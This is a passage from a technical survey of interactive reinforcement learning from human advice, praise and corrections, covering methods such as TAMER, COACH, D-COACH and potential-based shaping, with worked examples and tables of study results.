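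In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the clusters with a neural network called an encoder. They first trained it to predict a skilled teacher's action from the last 16 states. The encoder turns these states into a list of numbers, and states that call for similar actions tend to get similar lists. The agent stores each list with the advised action. Later, it looks up the five stored lists most similar to its current one, using only those above a similarity threshold. It takes a majority vote of the stored actions if they are discrete or an average if they are continuous, and ignores the result if the actions differ too much.

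The four test tasks were pole balancing with two possible pushes, pole balancing with a continuous force, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and Ant without information about its body's velocity. The adviser gave advice on half the steps and was always correct. The table gives the average number of times each agent reused advice.

| How the agent matches states | Pole, two pushes | Pole, continuous force | Ant | Ant, velocity hidden |
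|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder (LSTM network) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Encoder (Mamba network) | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The encoder sped up early learning in all four tests. In Ant, it did so even though the agent reused advice less often than with the clusters, so the relevance of the reused advice mattered more than the amount. Ant had only two clusters, so an agent using them could easily apply advice from one posture to a very different one.

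Sharing advice between states also spreads it to states where it is wrong. With a continuous force, the agent using the encoder was ahead early on but later made worse choices, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging advice that no longer fitted. Averaging can also turn two good recommendations into a bad one. For example, if the coffee robot may pass the laptop 30 cm to the left or 30 cm to the right, the average route goes straight over it. The check for disagreement is meant to catch such cases, but its threshold needs tuning. In Ant, a looser similarity threshold gave a faster start but then stopped the agent from converging. The method also remained sensitive to an adviser who was wrong 10% of the time, because the encoder can identify similar states but not incorrect advice.

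Another limitation is that the encoder needs recordings of a skilled teacher before any advice begins. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from this extra information. Their training procedure also produces a network that predicts the teacher's actions, but they discard it and did not test whether using it to copy the teacher would have worked as well.

### Newtonian Action Advice

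Bignold and colleagues phase out advice so that reward eventually determines the agent's actions. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) gives the person's advice priority instead. Its algorithm treats advice as a push on an object that friction eventually stops. After "go right", the agent keeps going right for S steps and stores the advice for each state along the way that has none yet. When it returns to one of these states, it follows the stored advice unless the person has replaced it. In states without advice, it learns from reward. S is the number of seconds the advice should last times the number of steps per second, so advice that lasts 4 seconds in a game with 2 steps per second gives S = 8.

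In the game used to test the algorithm, the agent has to carry an injured person out of a building with a radiation leak. With S = 5, the advice "down" and "right" was enough for the agent to take the shortest route in every game, with a reward of 102. Four pieces of advice took it along a route further from the radiation, for a reward of 100. An agent that maximised reward would eventually go back to the shorter route, but this agent keeps to the detour until the person says otherwise.

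An agent follows mistaken advice for as long as it follows good advice. When a simulated adviser spoke at random on 20% of steps, agents with S = 5 started better than agents with S = 1 but later did worse, because they kept following advice into walls and bumping into them repeatedly. Krening and Feigh point out that a person would see this and step in, which is a reasonable defence as long as someone is watching.

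Twenty-four people trained both the Newtonian agent and one that used Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping. They found the Newtonian agent less frustrating, more intelligent, clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond and better at the task. It also earned more reward after less training time, and the number of inputs did not differ significantly between the two agents.

This comparison doesn't show how much the "push" contributed. People trained the Newtonian agent with the four words "up", "down", "left" and "right". They trained the other agent with spoken praise and criticism in their own words. Software transcribed these comments, then classified them as positive or negative using a model trained on film reviews. The frustration may therefore have come partly from misheard or misclassified comments, and partly from having to judge moves instead of directing them.

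### Can advice safely become part of the reward?

Adding praise to the reward can lead an agent to walk in circles collecting it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to rewards that do not come from a potential. A potential Φ(s) is a number for each state, typically higher for more promising ones. Potential-based shaping adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

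F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 1 when the coffee robot is one step from its owner, 0 when it is two steps away, and 0 after it hands over the cup. The discount factor is 0.9. From one step away, stepping back adds a reward of −1, and stepping forward again adds 0.9. If the robot repeats this forever, the discounted total is −1 + 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.66 − 0.66 + … = −1. Handing over the cup also adds −1, so the robot's choice between the two depends only on the real reward for delivery.

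The same cancellation happens on every path. Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves −Φ(s) for the starting state. This requires that potentials are bounded and that states which end the task have a potential of 0. The action values then become

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

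Shaping can still make learning faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as starting the agent's Q-values at the potential. Good advice therefore gives the agent better first guesses, which experience can correct.

But people recommend actions and rarely think in potentials. A potential can depend on the action as well as the state, but then Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

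Dynamic potential-based advice was an attempt to turn any advice into a potential while the agent learns. If R_adv(s, a) is the adviser's reward for an action, the method learns Φ as the long-term value of −R_adv. Once Φ settles, with a predictable next step, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R_adv(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Putting this into the shaping formula gives F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_adv(s, a). The agent therefore receives the raw advice as a reward, which potentials were supposed to prevent. Starting Φ at 0 does not make this harmless, because the agent has to add back the current Φ, not the initial one. The method's designers had thought there would be nothing to add back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise states the classical guarantee only for potentials that do not change over time.

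Because of this error, agents using the original method never settled on the best route in a two-by-two grid where the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. Adding back the current Φ solved this but removed the benefit of good advice. While Φ was still changing, the correction counteracted the advice, and the agents learned more slowly than they would have without it.

Policy invariant explicit shaping keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the real reward and, separately, a long-term value Φ from the advice, this time with its ordinary sign. It then chooses the action with the highest

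Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. This resembles action biasing, except that Φ includes the later consequences of following the advice. Good advice sped up learning in a grid world, pole balancing and Mountain Car. On the two-by-two grid, agents with bad advice found the best route soon after its influence ended. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule, which can waste time on bad advice and give too little weight to good advice.

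All these guarantees preserve the policy that is best under the designer's reward. If that reward doesn't account for the laptop, a robot whose owner has taught it to go around the laptop will start going over it again once ξ reaches 0.

### What if the agent does not understand the instruction?

So far the agent has known what "left" means. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) studies a robot that recognises a gesture as an instruction but does not know which action it stands for. Suppose the owner taps the desk whenever the cup should go left. If the robot learns by trial and error that it should move the cup left when the cup is beside the laptop, it can guess that a tap means "left" and use this when the owner taps while the cup is beside a phone.

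The robot counts the gestures it has seen in each state and treats the most frequent one as the instruction for that state. When experience raises or lowers its preference for an action in that state, it changes the preference for that action linked to the gesture by the same amount. To choose an action, it compares two policies, one for the state and one for the gesture, and follows the one with the larger gap in probability between its two most likely actions.

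This reduces how much the robot has to learn, because many states share a gesture. With |S| states, |A| actions and |I| gestures, the robot learns about |S| + |I| × |A| quantities instead of |S| × |A|. For 864 states, 9 actions and 9 gestures, that is 945 instead of 7,776.

In simulation, 99% of training sessions on an object-sorting task succeeded within 103 steps when the robot had both gestures and right/wrong labels, compared with 503 steps with labels alone. In a maze, the same measure was 39 steps with gestures and 393 without. Providing gestures in only half of the maze's states still reduced it to 113. When 30% of gestures were wrong, it was 253 steps, but when 50% were wrong, it rose to 1,756, compared with 393 without gestures.

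A robot that learned the maze from reward alone could also misunderstand correct gestures. Where two routes were equally good, it might succeed by going down while the teacher pointed right, and conclude that pointing right meant "down". It needed 67,000 steps with gestures in half of the states, compared with 25,000 without any gestures. Right/wrong labels solved this problem by letting the teacher reject the wrong interpretation.

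Najar and colleagues also tried the method on a real two-armed robot that sorted objects. In the harder version of the task, the robot had not fully learned after an hour when it used labels alone, but it learned within 24 minutes when it also used gestures. Adding gestures reduced the average teaching per session from 466 labels to 165 labels and 50 gestures. The only teacher was the first author, who used one gesture for each action and could see on the robot's screen which gesture it had recorded for the current state.

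## Do people give feedback the way algorithms assume?

An owner who warmly praises the coffee robot the first time it goes around the laptop may barely react the fiftieth time. The move is still just as good, but an algorithm that treats praise as a measure of the move's quality will rate the move lower. Algorithms that learn from praise and blame therefore need an assumption about what the feedback measures, and researchers have tested several such assumptions on people.

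### TAMER predicts the praise

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for tasks with no reward formula at all. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the number a person would give for taking action a in state s. It repeats these steps:

1. Add up the praise and blame received since the last step, and call the total h.
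2. If h is not 0, move the prediction for the previous action part of the way towards it: Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)].
3. In the new state, take the action with the highest prediction.

When the person gives no feedback (h = 0), the agent learns nothing, since the person may not be watching. The agent also does not need to experiment at random, because if it keeps choosing a bad action, the person's criticism lowers its prediction for that action until another action has a higher one.

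TAMER ignores future praise, so it has no incentive to walk in circles to collect more. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered where a move leads, so praise can be treated as a direct label for the move. This gives the trainer more work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a person could use TAMER to teach a backflip without being able to do one, but would have to work out which movements deserve credit and watch for harmful long-term consequences.

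In fast tasks, the agent has often taken several more actions by the time the person reacts. TAMER handles this by dividing credit for each feedback signal among recent steps, according to how likely each step was to have prompted the signal. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all reaction delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If praise arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

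Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The best search algorithm in the comparison cleared 586,103 after 3,000 games, but it had learned nothing in the first 500. Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car, and over 20 attempts these agents needed less total time to reach the top than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The four trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

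Ĥ, Knox and Stone's model of the trainer's feedback, depends only on the state and the action. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues calls such a model policy-independent, because it assumes that a move earns the same feedback however the agent usually behaves. Knox and Stone suspected that this assumption was wrong and that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they chose a learning method that could adapt to changing feedback by overwriting its earlier predictions.

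### One step, three reactions

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this suspicion by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. People rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

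The dog walked to the goal three times, following a script that ignored the feedback. Its first two walks were bad for one group, alright for another and good for the last. The third walk was alright for everyone, so its first step was the same action in the same place for all three groups. These were the ratings of that step:

| First two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
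| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less praise as an agent improves, but the trainers could have been getting tired. Tiredness cannot explain why one group praised a step that the other two criticised. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on how the agent behaved before.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the form of that dependence. The group that saw an improvement differed significantly from both of the others, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. People rewarded progress, but there is no sign that they punished a decline more than a lack of progress. They may also have disliked seeing a dog ignore two rounds of their feedback. And because the researchers had described the dog's skill and shown all three routes, people had more reason to compare the routes than in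 ordinary teaching.

People may also have compared the step with what they had just seen rather than with the dog's usual behaviour. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (2020) studies it in feedback to learning agents. The two comparisons give the same answer for a dog that walks the same way twice, but they can differ for a robot that is still experimenting, because the last thing the owner saw may have been a rare mistake.

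### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage of an action over the current policy's average. MacGlashan and colleagues use three actions to show how this can turn praise into criticism. Suppose the coffee robot can go over the laptop, which is worth −1, make a wide detour worth 6, or make a short detour worth 8. Subtracting the policy's average value from each gives these advantages:

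| What the robot usually does | Average value | Over the laptop | Wide detour | Short detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes over (90%, 5%, 5%) | −0.2 | −0.8 | +6.2 | +8.2 |
| Makes a wide detour (10%, 80%, 10%) | 5.5 | −6.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Makes a short detour (5%, 5%, 90%) | 7.45 | −8.45 | −1.45 | +0.55 |

People strongly praise the wide detour while the robot is still endangering the laptop, but criticize it once the robot has learned the short detour. Their praise for the short detour shrinks towards zero as the robot adopts it. Animal trainers deliberately give feedback in both of these ways.

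Fading praise also causes trouble for TAMER. Suppose it has learned to predict 8.2 for the short detour and 6.2 for the wide one. As the owner's praise for the short detour fades to 0.55, TAMER's prediction for it falls too. Once that prediction drops below 6.2, the robot goes back to the wide detour, although the owner has never criticised the short one.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or actor-critic COACH, for this kind of feedback. It stores the policy in adjustable parameters θ, and ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which to change them to make action a more likely in state s. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which the total expected reward J rises fastest:

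∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a), with the sums over states s and actions a.

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits a state, with later visits discounted. An agent that follows its policy visits states in roughly these proportions, so it can learn from each state as it reaches it. But it also takes some actions more often than others, which gives those actions extra weight that isn't in the formula. Dividing each update by π(a | s) removes this extra weight.

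Subtracting the same number from every Q in a state changes nothing, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. If that number is V(s), what remains is the advantage:

Δθ = α × A(s, a) × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s).

An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which learns V and estimates the advantage A(s, a) as r + γV(s′) − V(s). Actor-critic COACH has no critic and uses the person's feedback f in place of A(s, a) when it updates the policy.

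Suppose the robot has only two routes, one over the laptop and the short detour, and chooses each half the time. It keeps one preference score per route and picks routes in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. The detour's advantage is then 4.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one piece of feedback equal to that advantage raises the detour's probability from 50% to 61%. When the robot already takes the detour 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.9, and the same update rule raises the probability only to 90.2%.

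### What does convergence require?

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, actor-critic COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. People can't strictly meet this condition because the advantage depends on the policy's probabilities. As MacGlashan and colleagues note, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know them. In practice, trainers estimate the policy by watching the learner.

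Some errors in that estimate do no harm, however. Suppose the robot now makes the detour 90% of the time but its owner still thinks it is 50%. The owner gives the detour 4.5 instead of 0.9 and the trip over the laptop −4.5 instead of −8.1. Both ratings are 3.6 too high, so the error cancels on average, as V(s) did, although individual updates become noisier. But an error that favours one action does not cancel. If the owner enjoys watching wide detours and adds 3 points for each, the robot will learn to prefer wide detours to short ones.

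MacGlashan and colleagues also tested what happens when the feedback does not match the algorithm's assumptions. In a simulated grid, the agent had to reach a goal worth +5 while avoiding six squares worth −1 each. They ran each combination of three algorithms and three kinds of feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | Actor-critic COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the goal, penalty for forbidden squares | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did poorly, but reached reasonable behaviour when feedback also affected earlier actions |
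| The same, plus praise for each correct move | Fell into loops of praise | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| The advantage under the current policy | Mostly did poorly, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the table doesn't show which one suits people. Actor-critic COACH coped better with TAMER's kind of feedback than TAMER did with COACH's. When each move always earns the same praise, COACH's update increases the expected praise for the next action, which is also TAMER's objective. But the comparison is flawed because, as MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, their simulated TAMER added each signal to a running total. Knox and Stone's algorithm instead moves its prediction towards the signal.

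### Teaching a robot that acts 30 times a second

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to what they see. MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so praise could arrive anywhere from 6 to 24 actions late. Their real-time version of actor-critic COACH assigns feedback to the action 6 steps earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before that. It does this with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions:

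e ← λe + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s), followed by Δθ = α × f × e.

The decay rate λ determines how far back in time the feedback applies. For ordinary praise and blame, the robot used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's share of the feedback about every 0.45 seconds. For a special "+4" reward, it used λ = 0.9999, which halves the share in nearly four minutes, long enough to credit everything the robot had done in a training session.

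A long trace credits each action with the feedback that follows it. If feedback is an advantage, the later feedback adds only noise, because the advantages in each state average to zero under the current policy. If people instead praise every good step equally, the robot can again gain more praise by walking in circles.

One of the researchers trained the TurtleBot with both algorithms. Actor-critic COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a pink ball, but failed at the two that combined several lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave the "+4" reward. With COACH, the robot learned to go to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER could not learn this way because it credits only actions from the last fraction of a second.

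TAMER also kept losing behaviors it had learned earlier, so the researchers built a case to show why. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. After they praised it once for this, it drove forward. Suppose TAMER predicted 4 for staying and 3 for driving. A single reward of 1, with α = 0.5, lowers the prediction for staying to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is below the prediction for driving. With actor-critic COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

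The failure is real, but the study gives little evidence of how often it would happen with ordinary trainers, because its trainer knew the theory and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. That pattern suits actor-critic COACH and misleads TAMER. Someone who praised every correct action equally would have caused less forgetting. Zhang and colleagues describe later versions of both algorithms that learn from screen images, including a TAMER agent that outperformed its trainers at the Atari game Bowling.

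### What people do with a reward button

In every state, the advantages add up to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. A trainer whose feedback was an advantage would therefore give equal amounts of praise and blame. But nearly all the trainers in Knox and Stone's 2014 study of praise-maximising agents gave more praise than blame.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found the same tendency when 18 people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie rarely did anything right. Some said in interviews that they expected praise to work better. The researchers also suggest that people may have given up on criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it. Actor-critic COACH cancels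 out extra praise if it is the same for every action, but it does not cancel out encouragement for particular mistakes.

The evidence on whether feedback tapers off is mixed. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) ran an agent in an online chat community for five months and collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. MacGlashan and colleagues cite this project and *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) among the studies in which feedback tapered off. Thomaz and colleagues expected the same from Sophie's teachers, but people gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, and many ended up rewarding nearly every action.

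One possible reason is that Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps, usually after failing and starting again. Several people said they realised only gradually that their feedback was helping, and then gave more of it. The result does not directly contradict the advantage model, because the model predicts weaker praise rather than fewer button presses. But it means an algorithm can't treat the amount of feedback as a sign of how well the agent is doing.

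People also used the reward to tell Sophie what to do next. They could click on an object to attach a reward to it, which the instructions described as feedback. But 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. TAMER and actor-critic COACH would both credit a reward meant as guidance to whatever the robot had done a moment earlier. In a follow-up study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a way to guide the robot's next action, and the robot's learning improved significantly on several measures.

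### Do people judge a competent robot more strictly?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied people who supervised a robot instead of rating it. Sixty participants watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it to a different place at any time. The arm followed a script of 64 trials, though participants believed they were teaching it. Without correction, a competent robot would succeed in 48 trials and an incompetent one in 16.

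The arm also moved in one of three ways. "Predictable" motion took a short, efficient path, "legible" motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could guess the target early, and "illegible" motion first headed for the wrong targets. The type of motion did not significantly affect how accurately people recognised which trials needed a correction.

Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and overlook its mistakes. They report the reverse: people corrected it earlier and more often needlessly, and let more of the incompetent robot's failures pass. Their explanation is that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. But the published averages do not fit together:

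| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures, as published | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| The same share, calculated from the first two rows | 26% | 1% |
| The same share, if the two column headings are swapped | 3.7% | 8.5% |

If people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's 48 failures, then about 5 of the 21 uncorrected trials were failures. That is 26%, far above the published 4.1%. Swapping the headings brings both calculated figures close to the published ones, so the labels may have been swapped in the analysis. If so, the results would support the original prediction that people overlook a competent robot's mistakes. The finding about timing may have the same problem.

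On either reading, the meaning of people's silence depended on the robot's competence. One robot's failures went uncorrected four times as often as the other's. An agent that learns from silence would have to keep revising its estimate of what silence means, because its competence changes during training.

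## How can an agent learn from "more" or "less"?

When a person tells a robot to move "further left", the robot still has to work out how far to go. In 2015 Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed an algorithm for such corrections called COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, or corrective COACH. It changes the policy directly, while other methods use the corrections to estimate the reward the person has in mind.

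Corrective COACH is for actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle or a speed. Right after the agent acts, the teacher can signal h = +1 for "more" or h = −1 for "less", separately for each number. The algorithm keeps two models. The policy P(s) gives the action in state s, and a model of the teacher, H(s), predicts the next signal as a number between −1 and 1. In a single state, each correction triggers three steps:

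1. Move the prediction towards the signal: H ← H + β(h − H), where β is a learning rate between 0 and 1.
2. Turn the new prediction into a step size: α = |H| + 0.05.
3. Assume that the action was wrong by h × e, where e is a constant that the designer chose in advance, and change the policy accordingly: P ← P + α × h × e.

If a teacher keeps correcting in the same direction, H moves towards +1 or −1 and the steps get larger. Corrections that alternate in direction keep H closer to 0 and make the steps smaller, which suits a teacher who is fine-tuning. The 0.05 ensures that every correction has some effect.

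### Five corrections to a steering angle

Suppose a small robot car drives straight into a bend where the correct steering angle is 12.5°. The designer sets e to 10° and β to 0.5, and H starts at 0. The teacher says "more" whenever the angle is too small and "less" whenever it is too large.

| Signal | Prediction H | Step | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | 0.50 | +5.5° | 5.5° |
| More | 0.75 | +8.0° | 13.5° |
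| Less | −0.13 | −1.8° | 11.8° |
| More | 0.44 | +4.9° | 16.6° |
| Less | −0.28 | −3.3° | 13.3° |

After five corrections, the car is within a degree of the right angle. With fixed steps of 10°, it would jump between 10° and 20° forever. The method also gives some protection against accidental presses. In the third row, a single "less" after two "mores" moves the angle by only 1.8°.

If the signals keep alternating, however, the steps never shrink to zero, because H settles at ±β/(2 − β), which here gives steps of 3.8°. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces them to 1.0°, but then the car needs five pushes instead of two to get past 12.5°. In *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019) saw such a slow start when COACH learned to balance a pole on a cart, and suspected that its small early steps were the cause.

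In a complete policy, P and H are weighted sums of features that overlap between similar states, so a correction in one bend also changes the steering in similar bends. For fast tasks, COACH divides each signal among recent actions, as TAMER does.

### Corrections as a guide for trial and error

Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Motor Skills using Policy Search and Human Corrective Advice*, first tested how well corrections work without any reward. Five people taught a simulated arm to write six letters. They gave five demonstrations of each letter by drawing it in front of a camera. Then they improved the result, either with five more demonstrations or by pressing keys while the arm wrote the letter five times. The key presses cut the error by 80%, while the extra demonstrations cut it by about 40%. On a real arm, the figures were 84% and 31%. Tracking a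 pen with a camera is a fairly clumsy way to record demonstrations, so a better interface might have narrowed the gap.

They then combined corrections with policy search, a kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy's parameters without estimating the value of states or actions. The robot makes a batch of attempts with slightly different parameters, scores each attempt with a formula, and shifts its parameters towards those that scored well. Normally, random noise varies the parameters between attempts. In the combined method, COACH changes them instead whenever the person corrects an attempt, and the next attempt starts from the corrected version. A mistaken correction tends to produce an attempt that scores badly, so it has little influence on the update.

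In one test, simulated arms had to reach a goal in half a second and pass through a given point on the way. In another, a real arm played ball-in-a-cup, swinging a ball on a string and catching it. The table gives the number of attempts before the simulated arms' cost fell by 95% or the real arm could catch the ball.

| Task | Search alone | Search with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with 2 joints | 210 | 50 |
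| Arm with 10 joints | About 330 | 30 |
| Arm with 50 joints | Not within 500 | 25 |
| Ball-in-a-cup, after one demonstration | 60 | 15 |
| Ball-in-a-cup, from scratch | 170 | About 20 |

In a simpler version with one moving point, corrections cut learning time by 83%. Celemin and colleagues report an overall gain of 4 to more than 40 times. The upper figure must come from the 50-joint arm, where search alone never reached the 95% mark, but the attempts in the table show only that the gain there was more than 20 times.

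Corrections helped most with the most complicated arm. The teachers corrected the position of the arm's hand, and software converted these corrections into joint angles. An arm with two joints often could not make the requested movement, while an arm with 50 could make it in many ways. Random search became harder with more joints, since each one added more useless variations to try.

The advantage did not always last. With two joints, search alone overtook the combined method after 280 attempts, and with ten it had caught up by the 500th. In ball-in-a-cup, corrections alone were the quickest way to catch the ball, taking about 10 attempts, but progress soon stopped because the teachers saw little left to correct once the ball was going in. The cost formula still measured how far the ball landed from the centre of the cup, so the combined method kept improving until about the 70th attempt.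 A smaller cup made the remaining errors visible, because the ball hit the rim. The teachers kept correcting for longer, and corrections alone did about as well as the combination. This part of the evidence is limited because there were only two teachers, one of whom co-wrote the paper.

### D-COACH and its memory

Both methods rely on hand-designed features. Wout and colleagues could not find workable ones for landing a simulated spacecraft, and COACH failed at the task. *CueLearner* (2025) describes the combination with policy search as incompatible with deep reinforcement learning and therefore limited to fairly simple tasks. CueLearner's feedback model infers the size of an error as well as its direction, so the agent can apply what it has learned in new states without asking the teacher again.

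*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-made features with a neural network. Its algorithm, Deep COACH (D-COACH), has no model of the teacher, so it uses the same size of change, e, for every signal h. If the network chose action a, its training target becomes a + h × e. The network trains on this target immediately, and the agent stores it in a replay buffer, a memory of recent corrections. The network also trains on random samples from the buffer after each correction and at every tenth step. For tasks with camera images, the researchers first trained another network to compress the images into a short list of numbers.

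In tests of the buffer, simulated teachers compared the agent's action with that of a trained policy and signalled the direction of the difference. In pole balancing and a car racing game, agents with a buffer learned more from advice that was wrong 20% of the time than agents without one learned from perfect advice. Some of this benefit probably came from extra training, because agents without a buffer made only one small update per correction. A fairer test would have allowed them several. Still, the result shows that an agent wastes a lot of information if it uses each correction only once.

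Ten people then trained agents in both tasks after about five minutes of practice. Their agents learned much faster than a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, though in pole balancing they did worse than agents trained by an error-free simulated teacher. In the racing game, the keys included some prior knowledge about driving, so "left", for example, also meant "accelerate less".

The best racing result came from one experienced teacher, who trained an agent for about 75 minutes. The agent scored an average of 903 ± 46 over 20 evaluations, each on 100 random tracks. The game counts as solved at 900, and the best reinforcement learning method in the comparison scored 906 ± 21. The 20 evaluation averages ranged from 895 to 909, so whether the agent had "solved" the game depended on which tracks it got. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also used D-COACH to teach a small real robot car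 to follow a track and keep to the right-hand lane, using only its camera and a person's corrections.

### Why old corrections go stale

Suppose the robot car now faces a sharper bend, where the right angle is 20°, and e is 5°. It steers 10°, the teacher says "more", and D-COACH stores a target of 15°. After further corrections the car steers 19°. If the network now trains on the stored target again, the steering angle moves back towards 15°. The teacher was right to say "more" at 10°, but the 15° target was only a guess at a better angle, and 19° is closer to the right one.

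D-COACH limits the damage by keeping a small buffer of corrections, 200 for pole balancing and 1,000 for racing. But an agent that remembers only recent corrections may fit the last few situations too closely and learn less from the teacher's work.

Wout and colleagues delete old corrections selectively. Their policy is a Gaussian process, which predicts an action and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. If a correction arrives in a state where this uncertainty is already fairly low, the new correction replaces the most similar stored example. Without this replacement, the policy would average the old and new actions. The method learned faster than COACH in three simulated tasks, but with four human teachers the difference was clear only in the spacecraft task.

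A later version, batched D-COACH, recalculates the targets instead. It learns to predict the teacher's signal from the state and the action. When it revisits the bend, it predicts what the teacher would say about the car's current angle and builds a new target from that, so the target is only as reliable as the prediction. The target should still be above the current angle when the car is at 19°, but below it at 21°.

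### Reading a correction as a set

The statement "the angle should be more than 10°" stays true no matter how well the car learns to drive. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections (CLIC), an algorithm that treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions instead of a single target.

Let a_r be the robot's action and a_h the corrected one, which for a direction is a_r + e × h. Three kinds of loss make increasingly weak demands on the policy:

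- An exact target gives −log π(a_h | s), which is lowest when a_h has all the probability.
- A set A gives −log π(A | s), where π(A | s) is the total probability of the actions in A. This is lowest when the policy chooses only from the set.
- A pairwise comparison gives max(0, log π(a_r | s) − log π(a_h | s)), which is zero as soon as a_h is at least as likely as a_r.

In the simplest case, A contains every action closer to a_h than to a_r. The next table compares the losses when the car can choose among five angles, tries 10° and receives the feedback "more", with e = 5°.

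| | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the correction | 20% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| What an exact target asks for | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| What the set asks for | 0% | 0% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| A policy that satisfies the comparison | 75% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

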